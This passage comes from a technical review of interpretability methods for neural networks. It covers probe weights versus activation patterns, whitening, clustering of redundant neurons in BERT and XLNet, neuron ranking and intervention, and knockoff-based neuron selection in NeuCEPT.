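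The true map is unknown for real brain recordings, but physics provides a partial check, which hidden layers lack. A single electrical source in the brain produces a smooth field on the scalp. In recordings from one resting person, the fields of fitted single sources correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98 and with the weights at 0.27 to 0.56.

### What the pattern assumes

The pattern shows which units vary with the probe's output, so it is a reliable guide to which units vary with the label only if the probe extracts the label well. In the example, as a penalty on the size of the weights grows, the weights approach the direction (1, 0) and the probe stops correcting for noise. Its output then contains all of unit 1's noise, which is correlated with unit 2, so the pattern approaches (1, 0.4) and falsely includes unit 2, which the weights had left out. Haufe and colleagues advise checking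 a probe's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. This seems especially important for probes on large layers, which researchers usually train with some penalty.

The transformation also can't separate the label from other properties that occur with it. If fur and ears usually appear together, the pattern of a fur probe will include neurons that respond only to ears.

Finally, the derivation assumes that a weighted sum is the right description. If the label is the exclusive-or of two neurons, the class means are equal, so a difference of means can't detect it. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to such cases with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear approximation to the model around a given input, then computes a pattern from the approximation's weights, using training data weighted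 by closeness to that input.

Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The three units are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier removes the disturbance from the first two units and multiplies the results, so its gradient with respect to the third unit is usually not zero. But the pattern's entry for the third unit is zero, because the three terms in that unit's covariance with the approximation's output cancel.

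However, this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the data vary about equally in all directions, so the local covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity and the pattern is nearly the same as the weights. The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough for a linear approximation to hold but large enough for the correlations to be visible. Gjølbye and colleagues report that, after extensive tuning, their method outperformed others on images with known answers.

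### Five ways to decorrelate the units

The weights would need no correction if the units were uncorrelated. Each entry of the pattern would then be the unit's weight times its variance, up to a common factor, so a unit would have zero weight exactly when its pattern entry was zero. Whitening replaces the units x with new units z = Wx that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Any matrix W with WᵀW = Σₓ⁻¹ does this, and there are infinitely many because whitened data stays white when rotated. Independent component analysis whitens the data first and then chooses a rotation.

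Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether decorrelating a model's inputs improves explanations of its predictions. They compared five transforms:

- Sphering uses W = Σₓ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Each new unit corresponds to one old unit.
- Symmetric orthogonalisation does the same with a matrix of average products, which equals the covariance matrix if the data have a mean of zero.
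- Optimal signal preservation uses the correlation matrix, so that differences in scale between units don't affect the result.
- Cholesky whitening processes the units in order. It only rescales the first, and it subtracts from each later unit whatever the earlier ones can linearly predict.
- Partial regression subtracts from each unit whatever all the others can linearly predict. The remainders may still be correlated, so it isn't strictly a whitening method.

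The data were 8 × 8 pixel images containing shapes made of four blocks, one like a T and one like an L. The correct explanation is known because only the pixels of these shapes determine the label. In one task the two shapes appeared at fixed places and a linear model could distinguish them. The other three tasks were nonlinear. In the first of these the shapes multiplied the background, in the second they moved and rotated, and in the third they determined the label by an exclusive-or. The backgrounds were random noise, either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed so that neighbouring pixels were correlated. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because a model can use them to estimate the noise behind a shape.

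Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network from scratch for each transform, and required every model to reach at least 80% accuracy on test images. They then applied 16 attribution methods and scored the results by precision and earth mover's distance. If the shape covers k pixels, precision is the fraction of them that are among the k top-ranked pixels. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to move the importance scores onto the shape, where work depends on both how much importance moves and how far.

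Explanations were less precise on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. On average over all methods and tasks, sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation recovered most of the lost precision. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes helped, but less. The gains varied between attribution methods and models, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against suppressors.

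### Does whitening remove the suppressor's weight?

They also applied each transform to the two-unit problem and then calculated the best weights. Only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. The results for the numbers used here are as follows.

| Transform | Size of unit 2's weight relative to unit 1's | Explanations of the images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Worse than on independent noise |
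| Sphering | 0.37 | Among the best |
| Symmetric orthogonalisation, as defined above | 0.37 | Among the best |
| Optimal signal preservation | 0.31 | Among the best |
| Cholesky, unit 1 first | 0.69 | Smaller gains |
| Partial regression | 0 | Smaller gains |

The result of Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the units. If unit 2 comes first, unit 1 becomes x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is already the best probe, so unit 2 needs no weight. The appendix by Clark and colleagues gives unit 2 a nonzero weight in this order too, apparently because the calculation reorders the units without reordering their class means.

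The weight of 0.37 after whitening applies to a new unit 2, which is proportional to x₂ − 0.25x₁. The new unit has a correlation of 0.94 with the old one, but unlike the old one it carries some information about the label, which it predicts correctly 62% of the time. Weights on whitened units are proportional to the differences between their class means, so 0.37 accurately describes the new unit, but it would be misleading to read it as a partly corrected weight for the old one.

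The same mixing affects the images, where sphering spreads some information about the label into background pixels near a shape. The scores still count any importance assigned to those pixels as false. Clark and colleagues warn that mixing is unavoidable when the data contain more underlying signals than features. This is normally the case in a network with superposition.

Partial regression has the opposite problem. It turns unit 1 into x₁ − 0.8x₂ and unit 2 into x₂ − 0.4x₁. The new unit 2 has zero weight even though it predicts the label correctly 71% of the time, so anyone who relied on the weights would overlook it. The new units are also still correlated, with a correlation of −0.57 instead of the original 0.57.

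Clark and colleagues expect the zero weight to disappear with more than two units, but it should remain for the exact best linear classifier. That classifier's output is dᵀΣₓ⁻¹x, where d is the difference between the class means, and entry j of Σₓ⁻¹x is the remainder of unit j divided by that remainder's variance. If a unit's class means are equal, its remainder therefore gets zero weight, as long as the covariance matrix Σₓ is invertible. The weak results on images probably have other causes, such as the three nonlinear tasks. Smoothing also makes each pixel highly predictable from its neighbours, so the remainders are very small.

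### Whitening a layer of a finished network

Clark and colleagues whitened the inputs and trained new models on them. Whitening is known to change how networks train, so some of the improvement may come from the new models learning something different. Retraining an existing network would also change the network a researcher is trying to explain.

A probe trained without a penalty on whitened activations makes the same predictions as one trained on the original activations, and its weights are the pattern of the whitened units. But the Haufe transformation gives the pattern of the original neurons without mixing them, so whitening has little advantage for finding out which neurons reflect a label.

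Whitening a layer after training changes only how we describe its activations, because the later layers still use the original coordinates. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has learned to cancel noise as the probe did, by computing x₁ − 0.8x₂. In whitened coordinates its weights are proportional to (1, −0.37), but it still computes the same number from the same two neurons.

This also affects cuts, because changing one sphered unit changes both original units. Lowering sphered unit 2 by 1 while holding sphered unit 1 fixed lowers original unit 2 by 0.94 and original unit 1 by 0.35. If the original units are ReLU outputs, the cut can also push one of them below zero, giving the later layers a value that no input produces.

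## Keeping one neuron from each correlated group in BERT and XLNet

Whitening makes neurons uncorrelated by mixing them. A researcher can instead leave the neurons unchanged and study a subset without near-duplicates. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) did this in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* by grouping correlated neurons and keeping one from each group. They used the language models BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, and XLNet, which learns by predicting words one at a time.

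### How the clustering works

BERT-base has 12 layers plus an embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Each of these 13 layers produces 768 numbers per token, and Dalvi and colleagues call each of the 9,984 numbers a neuron. Elhage and colleagues usually wouldn't call them neurons, because they are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. Different axes would give different correlations and therefore different clusters.

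The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on about 44,000 tokens of text and record every neuron's value on each token.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation r for all pairs of neurons, about 50 million of them.
3. Define the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|. Neurons that always rise together have distance 0, and so do neurons that always move in opposite directions.
4. Start with each neuron as its own cluster and keep merging the two closest clusters until none are closer than a chosen threshold. The distance between two clusters is the average over all pairs with one neuron in each, a rule known as average linkage.
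5. Keep one neuron from each cluster at random, and train classifiers on the neurons that remain.

NeuroX, an open-source toolkit from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), implements this method. The function that returns the kept neurons is named "extract_independent_neurons" in the documentation (QCRI, *neurox.interpretation*). That name is too strong, since a low correlation doesn't rule out other kinds of dependence.

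Dalvi and colleagues tested the kept neurons on eleven tasks. Four involved labelling every word, for example with its part of speech, and seven involved classifying whole sentences, for example by whether they express a positive sentiment. They first trained the models further on each sentence task, so the number of clusters varies between tasks.

A threshold of 0.7 kept an average of 1,488 of BERT's neurons and removed the other 85%. The average score across the tasks was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for all the neurons. At a threshold of 0.9, the average fell to 72.5%. For XLNet, the paper reports that 92% of the neurons could be removed at a threshold of 0.7 without a loss in average accuracy.

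The paper reports dropping 92% of XLNet's neurons but 85% of BERT's because it averages XLNet's counts over only the four word tasks and BERT's over all eleven tasks. Averaging XLNet's counts over all eleven gives about 1,514 kept neurons, so 85% were dropped there too. On the word tasks alone, 92% of BERT's neurons were also dropped.

Dalvi and colleagues also found that, at a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters of correlated neurons lay within a single layer or adjacent layers. This is partly to be expected, because each layer adds its output to the values it received, so a coordinate often changes gradually from one layer to the next.

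### Are the dropped neurons redundant?

Dalvi and colleagues call two neurons redundant if they serve the same purpose when a classifier uses them as inputs for some task. This is much weaker than claiming that the neurons carry the same information or that the network could do without one of them.

A threshold of 0.7 is also very permissive. Two clusters can merge when the mean |r| between their neurons is only 0.3, and a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 to another predicts 9% of its variance. Individual pairs within a cluster can be even less correlated. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, A and C have 0.5, and B and C have 0.2. A and B merge first, and C then joins them because its average correlation with the pair is 0.35. If the random draw keeps B, C is dropped even though B predicts only 4% of C's variance.

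Even strongly correlated neurons may not be interchangeable. The two units in the earlier suppressor example had a correlation of 0.57, so they would share a cluster at NeuroX's default threshold of 0.5. Keeping only the informative unit leaves noise that the probe can no longer cancel, while keeping only the suppressor reduces the probe to chance accuracy. A stricter criterion, conditional independence, would drop a neuron only if it adds no information about the label once the others are known.

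Since BERT's average score barely changed, either such losses were rare or the remaining neurons made up for them. But the score is not a very demanding test. On one sentence task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, Dalvi and colleagues got 90.8% accuracy with ten neurons, compared with 91.2% with all 9,984. Their results for single layers are also a useful comparison. The table gives BERT's scores averaged over the individual tasks.

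| Input to the classifier | Neurons | Word tasks | Sentence tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 9,984 | 93.0% | 85.6% |
| One neuron per cluster, threshold 0.7 | 792 for word tasks, 1,885 for sentence tasks | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Layer 7 only | 768 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Layer 12 only | 768 | 92.6% | 85.2% |

Using all of layer 7 for the word tasks, or all of layer 12 for the sentence tasks, works slightly better than choosing one neuron per cluster, but clustering doesn't require knowing the right layer in advance. Because a classifier can also do well on a whole layer, correlated neurons included, its accuracy is weak evidence that the clusters identified the duplicates correctly.

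The test also left BERT unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from the classifier's input, but BERT still had to compute the dropped neurons in its lower layers to obtain the kept neurons in its higher ones. They saved time in running the model only by stopping at an earlier layer. To find out whether the network needs a neuron, they would have had to cut it and run the later layers.

Similar neurons may also have different roles in the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to a zebra's stripes and another that responds to a striped fish's stripes. The concepts are similar, but a model that has to distinguish the two animals may use the neurons very differently.

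### Explanations that name a randomly chosen neuron

Suppose a probe on the reduced set gives a large weight to neuron 212, and a researcher reports that BERT labelled a word as plural because neuron 212 was active. On the word tasks, a cluster contained about 13 neurons on average, and the one to keep was chosen at random. With a cluster of that size, another researcher who followed the same steps would have a 1 in 13 chance of keeping neuron 212, and would probably name a different neuron.

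If all 13 neurons are near copies, both explanations are correct but incomplete, and the researcher should name the whole cluster rather than treat the identity of one neuron as a finding. This works at a strict threshold, but at a threshold of 0.7 the cluster may contain neurons that have little in common, so a description that fits neuron 212 may not fit the rest.

The distance also causes difficulty because it uses the absolute value of the correlation, so two neurons with a correlation of −0.9 count as close. A probe can use either neuron by reversing the sign of the weight. An explanation has to reverse its meaning too, since "this neuron was active" corresponds to "that neuron was inactive". For cuts, the two neurons may not be substitutes.

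Dalvi and colleagues wanted smaller and faster classifiers, and their method achieves this. They didn't test whether explanations became more accurate or more stable.

### Two pitfalls in ranking neurons

A researcher can rank neurons by how relevant they are to a property such as tense or gender, instead of choosing at random. Researchers usually check a ranking by training a probe on the top k neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identify two problems with this. First, a good probe can be accurate even on badly chosen neurons, so accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. Second, accuracy measures whether neurons encode a property, which doesn't show that the model uses them.

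They compared three ranking methods, mainly on a multilingual version of BERT:

- Linear trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the size of their weights. Dalvi and colleagues used a version of this method to select neurons for particular tasks.
- Gaussian fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations and adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the predictions.
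- Probeless, which they introduced, ranks neurons by how much their mean value differs between labels. It requires no probe.

With two labels, a neuron's Probeless score is the absolute difference between its class means, which is also the absolute value of its entry in the activation pattern of an LDA probe. Probeless therefore gives a pure suppressor a score of zero, while Linear can rank the same neuron near the top.

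Antverg and Belinkov paired each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe to separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking. They also tested random and reversed rankings, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In slightly under half of these combinations, every ranking beat a random order and every reversed ranking did worse than random. In the others, one probe could do better with random or deliberately bad neurons than the other probe did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe often had higher accuracy, but a control task with random labels showed that it was more prone to memorising individual words.

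### Changing the top neurons

For the second pitfall, they changed the top-ranked neurons in one layer and checked which word the model then predicted. A successful change should alter only the intended attribute, so an intervention on tense should turn "makes" into "made", not "prepared". They measured the percentage of predictions with the correct dictionary form but the wrong value of the attribute.

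Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero usually did not increase the error rate, and neither did setting 200 to 300 to zero in layers 7 and 12. Most of the wrong predictions were common words such as "and" or, after 600 to 700 ablations, meaningless punctuation. Redundancy between neurons could explain this robustness, but the task was also easy because the model's input included the word it had to predict.

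They had more success with "translation", which moves each selected neuron from its mean for one label towards its mean for another:

hⱼ → hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(new) − qⱼ(old))

qⱼ is the mean value of neuron j for a label, and αⱼ sets the step size, from 8 for the top-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating 50 neurons chosen by Probeless made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of predictions had the right kind of error. Ablating 50 neurons from the same ranking made 1% wrong, and 0% had the right kind of error.

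The next table shows the percentage of the right kind of error at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

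Probeless usually had the largest effect with the fewest neurons, even though it generally did worse than the other two methods in the probing tests. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear did about as well as Probeless. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode a property overlap with those the model uses for it, but are not the same.

However, the comparison favours Probeless. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest difference. Translation therefore changes these neurons more in total than the same number selected by another method. Moving a neuron by eight times this difference can also take it outside its normal range.

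Dependence between neurons may explain part of the reversal in the rankings. If five neurons are copies of one another, Gaussian gains little by adding a second copy, so it selects neurons with new information instead. This is ideal for a probe with few inputs, and Gaussian did provide the best small sets for probing. But changing one copy leaves the other four with the old value. Probeless scores each neuron separately, so it would rank all five highly, and an intervention would then change them all. If this is right, removing duplicates makes a property easier to read but harder to change.

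Later results suggest that the choice of ranking matters less than these contrasts imply. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) compares six methods on three models and reports that the best ones share more than 60% of their top neurons. The Probeless method overlapped most with the others. Neurons in the last layer were the hardest to interpret, which the paper attributes to their high correlations.

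### Adding two neurons together

Correlated neurons may also be more useful together than either is alone. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested this on an early layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. They scored a direction's interpretability by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most, using a measure of similarity from another trained network. For every pair among the layer's 256 neurons, they put the two on the same scale, added them and calculated

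gain = score(a + b) − max[score(a), score(b)].

Klindt and colleagues call this gain "synergy", but it measures how similar the top images look and is unrelated to synergistic information about a label.

Most pairs of neurons became less interpretable when added together. More strongly correlated pairs tended to gain slightly more interpretability, but some uncorrelated pairs also produced a very interpretable direction. The most interpretable neurons gained the least from being added to another neuron. Klindt and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from macaque visual cortex.

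Both kinds of pair are a problem for clustering. When a correlated pair gains from addition, keeping only one neuron discards part of a clearer feature, so averaging the cluster would be better. When an uncorrelated pair gains, correlation is no basis for considering the two neurons together. The size of the gains is less certain, because the score depends on only five images per direction. With 32,640 pairs, some of the highest gains are probably due to chance. The similarity measure also agreed only moderately with human judgements.

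### Neuron groups in newer language models

The number of strongly correlated neurons depends on the model, so BERT's figure of 85% may not hold for other models. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of neurons with |r| above 0.8, a much stricter criterion than a clustering threshold of 0.7. They measured neurons after the nonlinear function inside a layer, where the axes are less arbitrary than in the residual stream. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the number of such pairs in the language model Phi-2 but made little difference in Llama-2-7B.

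Some recent work groups neurons by their contributions to the output instead of their activations. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) measures redundancy by correlating neurons' estimated contributions to the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. It counts only positive correlations, so it doesn't treat two neurons with opposite contributions as substitutes.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) also tested their groups with cuts. To find the groups, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron by multiplying its value by the derivative of the predicted token's log-probability. They then linked neurons that ranked in their layers' top five on the same prompts far more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and searched the resulting graph for tightly connected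 groups.

One group of six neurons, in six layers, promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of cuts by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of the next token don't change. They counted values of at least 0.7 as a disruption and values up to 0.2 as a preserved prediction. Zeroing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99. When they kept these six, plus four neurons that are important on most kinds of text, and zeroed the other 86,000 or so in those layers, the median was 0.053.

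Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, but removing several at once began to disrupt the predictions. Each neuron therefore looks redundant when removed alone, even though the group is necessary. Keeping one neuron and discarding the other five would probably break the behaviour, so an explanation of why the model wrote "essential" after "an" should include all six.

These results strengthen the case for treating groups of neurons as units, but so far the groups explain only a small part of what the model does. The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3%.

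## Choosing the neurons behind one prediction by conditional independence

Clustering by correlation compares neurons only with one another, so it can keep a neuron that has nothing to do with the prediction a researcher wants to explain. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) instead chooses neurons by how much they reveal about the output. A network may reach the same label in different ways. For example, the image classifier Inception-v3 gives the label "goldfish" to both a photograph of a single goldfish and one of a shoal. Vu and colleagues want to know whether the same internal process, or "mechanism", produces both predictions, and which "critical" neurons reveal it.

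### Working back from the output

The search starts at the output neuron for the predicted class. In the last hidden layer, it looks for the set of neurons with the most mutual information about that output neuron. In the layer before, it looks for the set with the most information about the neurons it has just found, and so on back to the input:

S_l = the set S in layer l that maximises I(Z_l^S ; Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}})

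Here Z_l^S stands for the values of the neurons in S, and S_{l+1} is the critical set in the next layer. A limit on complexity keeps the sets small. Vu and colleagues prove this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The search uses many inputs from the predicted class, so it returns the same critical neurons for every goldfish photograph. The individual prediction matters only in a later step, which clusters the inputs by their values on those neurons and treats each cluster as one mechanism. The method therefore explains the prediction for a single photograph by the cluster the photograph belongs to.

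### The Markov blanket

The Markov blanket of an output, within one layer, is the smallest set of neurons such that, once we know their values, the other neurons in the layer provide no further information about the output.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and the output is Y = A + B. A and B each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, while C is A plus independent noise of variance 1. The correlation with the output is 0.87 for A and B and 0.61 for C. But once we know A, C adds information only about the noise, which doesn't affect the output, so the blanket is {A, B}. NeuroX's clustering, at its default threshold of 0.5, would group A with C and keep C instead of A half the time.

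A and B both stay in the blanket even though they are correlated. The definition requires the neurons left out to be irrelevant given the chosen ones, but it allows the chosen ones to depend on one another as strongly as any others. So selecting a blanket doesn't solve the problems that dependence causes for cuts.

The blanket can also include a neuron that is independent of the output. In the earlier suppressor example, the probe computed x₁ − 0.8x₂, and its output was independent of unit 2. Unit 2 still belongs to the blanket of that output, because the output changes with unit 2 when unit 1 is held fixed. So being in the blanket, like having a large probe weight, doesn't show that a neuron detects the property in question.

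### A shortcut for each layer

Finding the critical set S_l requires the blanket of a whole group of neurons in the next layer. Vu and colleagues instead look for the blanket of the final output in each layer, so they can treat the layers separately.

The justification for this is a theorem. The critical set in each layer determines the critical set in the next, up to the output, so each critical set contains enough information to determine the output. If the smallest set that does this, the output's blanket, is unique, it must lie inside the critical set. Every neuron in the blanket is then also critical in the original sense, so a method that rarely selects neurons outside the blanket will rarely select non-critical ones.

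However, the shortcut can miss critical neurons. Suppose an earlier layer has neurons u and v, and the next layer computes A = u + v and B = u − v. The output A + B is 2u, so its blanket in the earlier layer is {u}. But determining A and B separately also requires v. The theorem limits false selections but not omissions.

### Knockoffs

Finding even the output's blanket exactly is impractical, so NeuCEPT uses model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed for problems such as finding the genes behind a disease. It compares each neuron with a fake copy:

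1. For every neuron Xⱼ, generate a knockoff X̃ⱼ without looking at the output. Swapping any set of neurons with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged. The knockoffs are therefore correlated with one another exactly as the real neurons are, and the knockoff of neuron 1 is as correlated with neuron 2 as neuron 1 itself is.
2. Fit a model that predicts the output from all the neurons and knockoffs together. A common choice is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.
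3. Give each neuron the score Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|, where bⱼ is the neuron's weight and b̃ⱼ is its knockoff's.
4. Find the smallest threshold t above zero for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q,

and select the neurons whose scores are at least t.

If a neuron adds no information about the output beyond what the other neurons provide, it has no systematic advantage over its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below −t therefore gives a conservative estimate of how many irrelevant neurons score above t. Candès and colleagues prove that the expected share of false selections is at most q, for any number of samples and any relationship between neurons and output. The expected share of correct selections, or precision, is therefore at least 1 − q.

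Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used activations from the small language model Pythia-70M to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The candidates were 512 units of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations by a few entries of a large learned dictionary. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 units passed it. At most 11 units can have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

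Knockoffs limit false selections but may miss many relevant units, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the units carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. Enkhbayar also presents the work as the first use of knockoffs in mechanistic interpretability, though NeuCEPT had applied them to neurons three years earlier.

### What must be known about the activations

The guarantee holds however the output depends on the neurons, but it requires knowing the neurons' joint distribution. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge. This suits neural networks in one way, because researchers can record activations on as many unlabelled inputs as they like.

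Hundreds of neurons still have a complicated joint distribution. A common approximation matches only the means and covariances, which is exact if the activations are Gaussian. ReLU activations are not Gaussian, because they are exactly zero on many inputs, and a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping a neuron with its knockoff therefore changes the joint distribution, so an irrelevant neuron's score may no longer be positive exactly half the time. Enkhbayar's Gaussian knockoffs have the same weakness, because most entries of a sparse autoencoder are meant to be zero on most inputs.

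Vu and colleagues estimate the distribution from samples. They rely on robustness tests by Candès and colleagues, in which false selections rarely exceeded the target even when the covariances were only roughly estimated. Vu and colleagues don't check the precision on neurons, for which nobody knows the true Markov blanket.

### Tests on networks with a prior task

The mechanisms of a trained network are usually unknown too, so Vu and colleagues tried to build some in. They trained LeNet, a small classifier, to recognise the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, then trained it further to classify them only as even or odd. They expected the final network to keep using what it had learned about individual digits, which would give it five mechanisms for "even" and five for "odd". They did the same with the larger network VGG11 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of six kinds of animal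 and four kinds of object. The second task there was to tell animals from objects. Control networks learned only the second task.

They then clustered the images by their values on the selected neurons and compared the clusters with the original labels, using the entropy

Σ p(y, c) log₂ [1 / p(y | c)],

where c is the cluster and y the original label. This is the average number of bits still needed to identify the digit once the cluster is known. With five equally common digits, it is 2.32 if the clusters are useless and 0 if each contains a single digit. If one cluster mixes two digits equally and the others are pure, it is 0.4.

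The baselines were four attribution methods: saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. For each method, Vu and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all images of the class and kept the neurons with the highest totals. The clustering used 10 neurons in LeNet and 30 or 100 in VGG11.

In LeNet, the neurons chosen by NeuCEPT separated the original digits clearly, and the entropy was lowest with five clusters, as expected. The results for VGG11 were similar, but no number of clusters stood out. NeuCEPT's entropy was also consistently lower in the networks with a prior task than in the controls, while some baselines showed a difference of around zero at certain layers. Vu and colleagues also added noise to a layer while partly protecting the selected neurons. In most experiments, protecting NeuCEPT's neurons preserved more accuracy than protecting the baselines' neurons.

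These comparisons are less decisive than they look. As Vu and colleagues note, the baselines favour neurons that contribute to every image of a class, and such neurons can't distinguish the images from one another. Randomly chosen neurons, or those that vary most within the class, would have been a harder test. Low entropy shows only that the selected neurons still encode the digit. The network may have kept this information from its first task without using it for the second. The information was especially likely to survive in VGG11, because Vu and colleagues froze its layers up to the sixth convolutional layer during the second stage.

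The required precision also varied, from 0.9 to 0.98 for LeNet and from 0.4 to 0.8 for VGG11. A setting of 0.4 allows 60% of the selected neurons to be false on average. A setting of 0.98 means q = 0.02, and since the numerator in the threshold formula is at least 1, the method must select at least 50 neurons or none. The ten neurons used for clustering were then a further selection, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Vu and colleagues also ran the knockoffs 50 times to get more stable results, but the theorem applies to the list from a single run.

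The clusters can be useful even if the list of neurons is uncertain. In CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, 60.6% of all pneumonia predictions were correct. NeuCEPT found one group of 150 pneumonia predictions of which only 36.7% were correct, and another of 180 of which 91.3% were correct. A doctor could use this difference to judge how much to trust a prediction.

### Copies and near copies

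Suppose neuron A has an exact copy, A′. If A belongs to a blanket, replacing it with A′ gives another blanket of the same size, so the smallest blanket is no longer unique. The theorem behind NeuCEPT's shortcut then fails, because the output's blanket might contain A while the critical set contains A′.

Candès and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling a neuron relevant only if it adds information about the output when all the other neurons are known. By this definition, neither copy is relevant, so selecting either one counts as an error under the knockoff guarantee, even if the output depends only on these two neurons.

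The blanket also doesn't show what a cut would do. If the output is A + A′, either neuron alone is enough to predict it, so a blanket contains only one of them. Zeroing the other one would still halve the output.

Near copies have a unique blanket in principle, but knockoffs have little power to find it. Each knockoff must have the same correlations with the other neurons as the original, which forces it to resemble the original closely. For two neurons with a correlation ρ of at least 0.5, the standard constructions give a correlation of 2ρ − 1 between each neuron and its own knockoff. This correlation is 0.6 when ρ = 0.8 and 0.98 when ρ = 0.99. The neuron and its knockoff are then nearly interchangeable in the model, so the score stays near zero and the method selects neither neuron.

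The simplest construction makes this worse in a large layer. It lets every neuron differ from its knockoff only as much as the most predictable combination of neurons permits, so a single pair of exact copies makes every knockoff identical to its original. Better constructions can confine the problem to the copied pair.

The 2016 paper's remedy is to cluster highly correlated variables first and choose one representative from each cluster. NeuCEPT similarly merges neurons into groups. This restores some statistical power, but the result then applies to groups, not individual neurons. A researcher who reports a single representative as the neuron behind the prediction repeats the problem seen with the randomly kept neurons in BERT.

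### Are the conditions mild?

Vu and colleagues assume that the blanket is unique "under very mild conditions" on the joint distribution. Uniqueness usually requires the intersection property. In its simplest form, this property means that if A adds nothing about the output once B is known, and B adds nothing once A is known, then the output is independent of A and B together. It fails when A and B are exact copies of each other and carry information about the output. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that some discrete distributions also violate it.

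Peters (2014) shows in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* that the intersection property holds whenever every combination of values has a positive probability density. It can fail even when neither variable is an exact copy of the other. In Peters's example, A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B is A plus noise of at most 0.3. The response is 0 in the lower group and 10 in the upper one, plus its own noise. Either variable is enough to tell which group a point belongs to, so once one is known, the other adds no information about the response, even though the response depends on the two together. Neurons in a classifier could easily behave like this, with one group of values for single fish and another for shoals.

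Determinism makes the assumption harder to satisfy. If a layer has more neurons than the layer before it, its activations can't fill the whole space, and some neurons may be exact functions of others. Candès and colleagues give an example in which X₃ = X₁ − X₂ and the response depends on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the three variables determine the sum, so there are three equally good blankets, and by their definition none of the variables is relevant.

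If no neuron in a layer is a function of the others, the blanket may instead be too large to be useful. The output score is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, so every neuron with a nonzero weight adds some information. Training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so the blanket is nearly the whole layer, and even a random selection from that layer would have high precision.

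The conditions therefore aren't mild for a trained network. They probably fail in wide layers with redundant neurons, and where they hold, the guarantee may be of little help in identifying which neurons matter most. NeuCEPT's list is better understood as the neurons that were useful in a regression on the available data. The list can still be a good starting point for cuts, but the precision figure isn't a reason to be more confident in a particular neuron.

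### Proofs from neuron states

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, explain a prediction without assumptions about probabilities. Their explanation is a condition on the input, and every possible input that meets it is guaranteed to receive the predicted class. A logical solver proves this by showing that no input can meet the condition and receive a different class.

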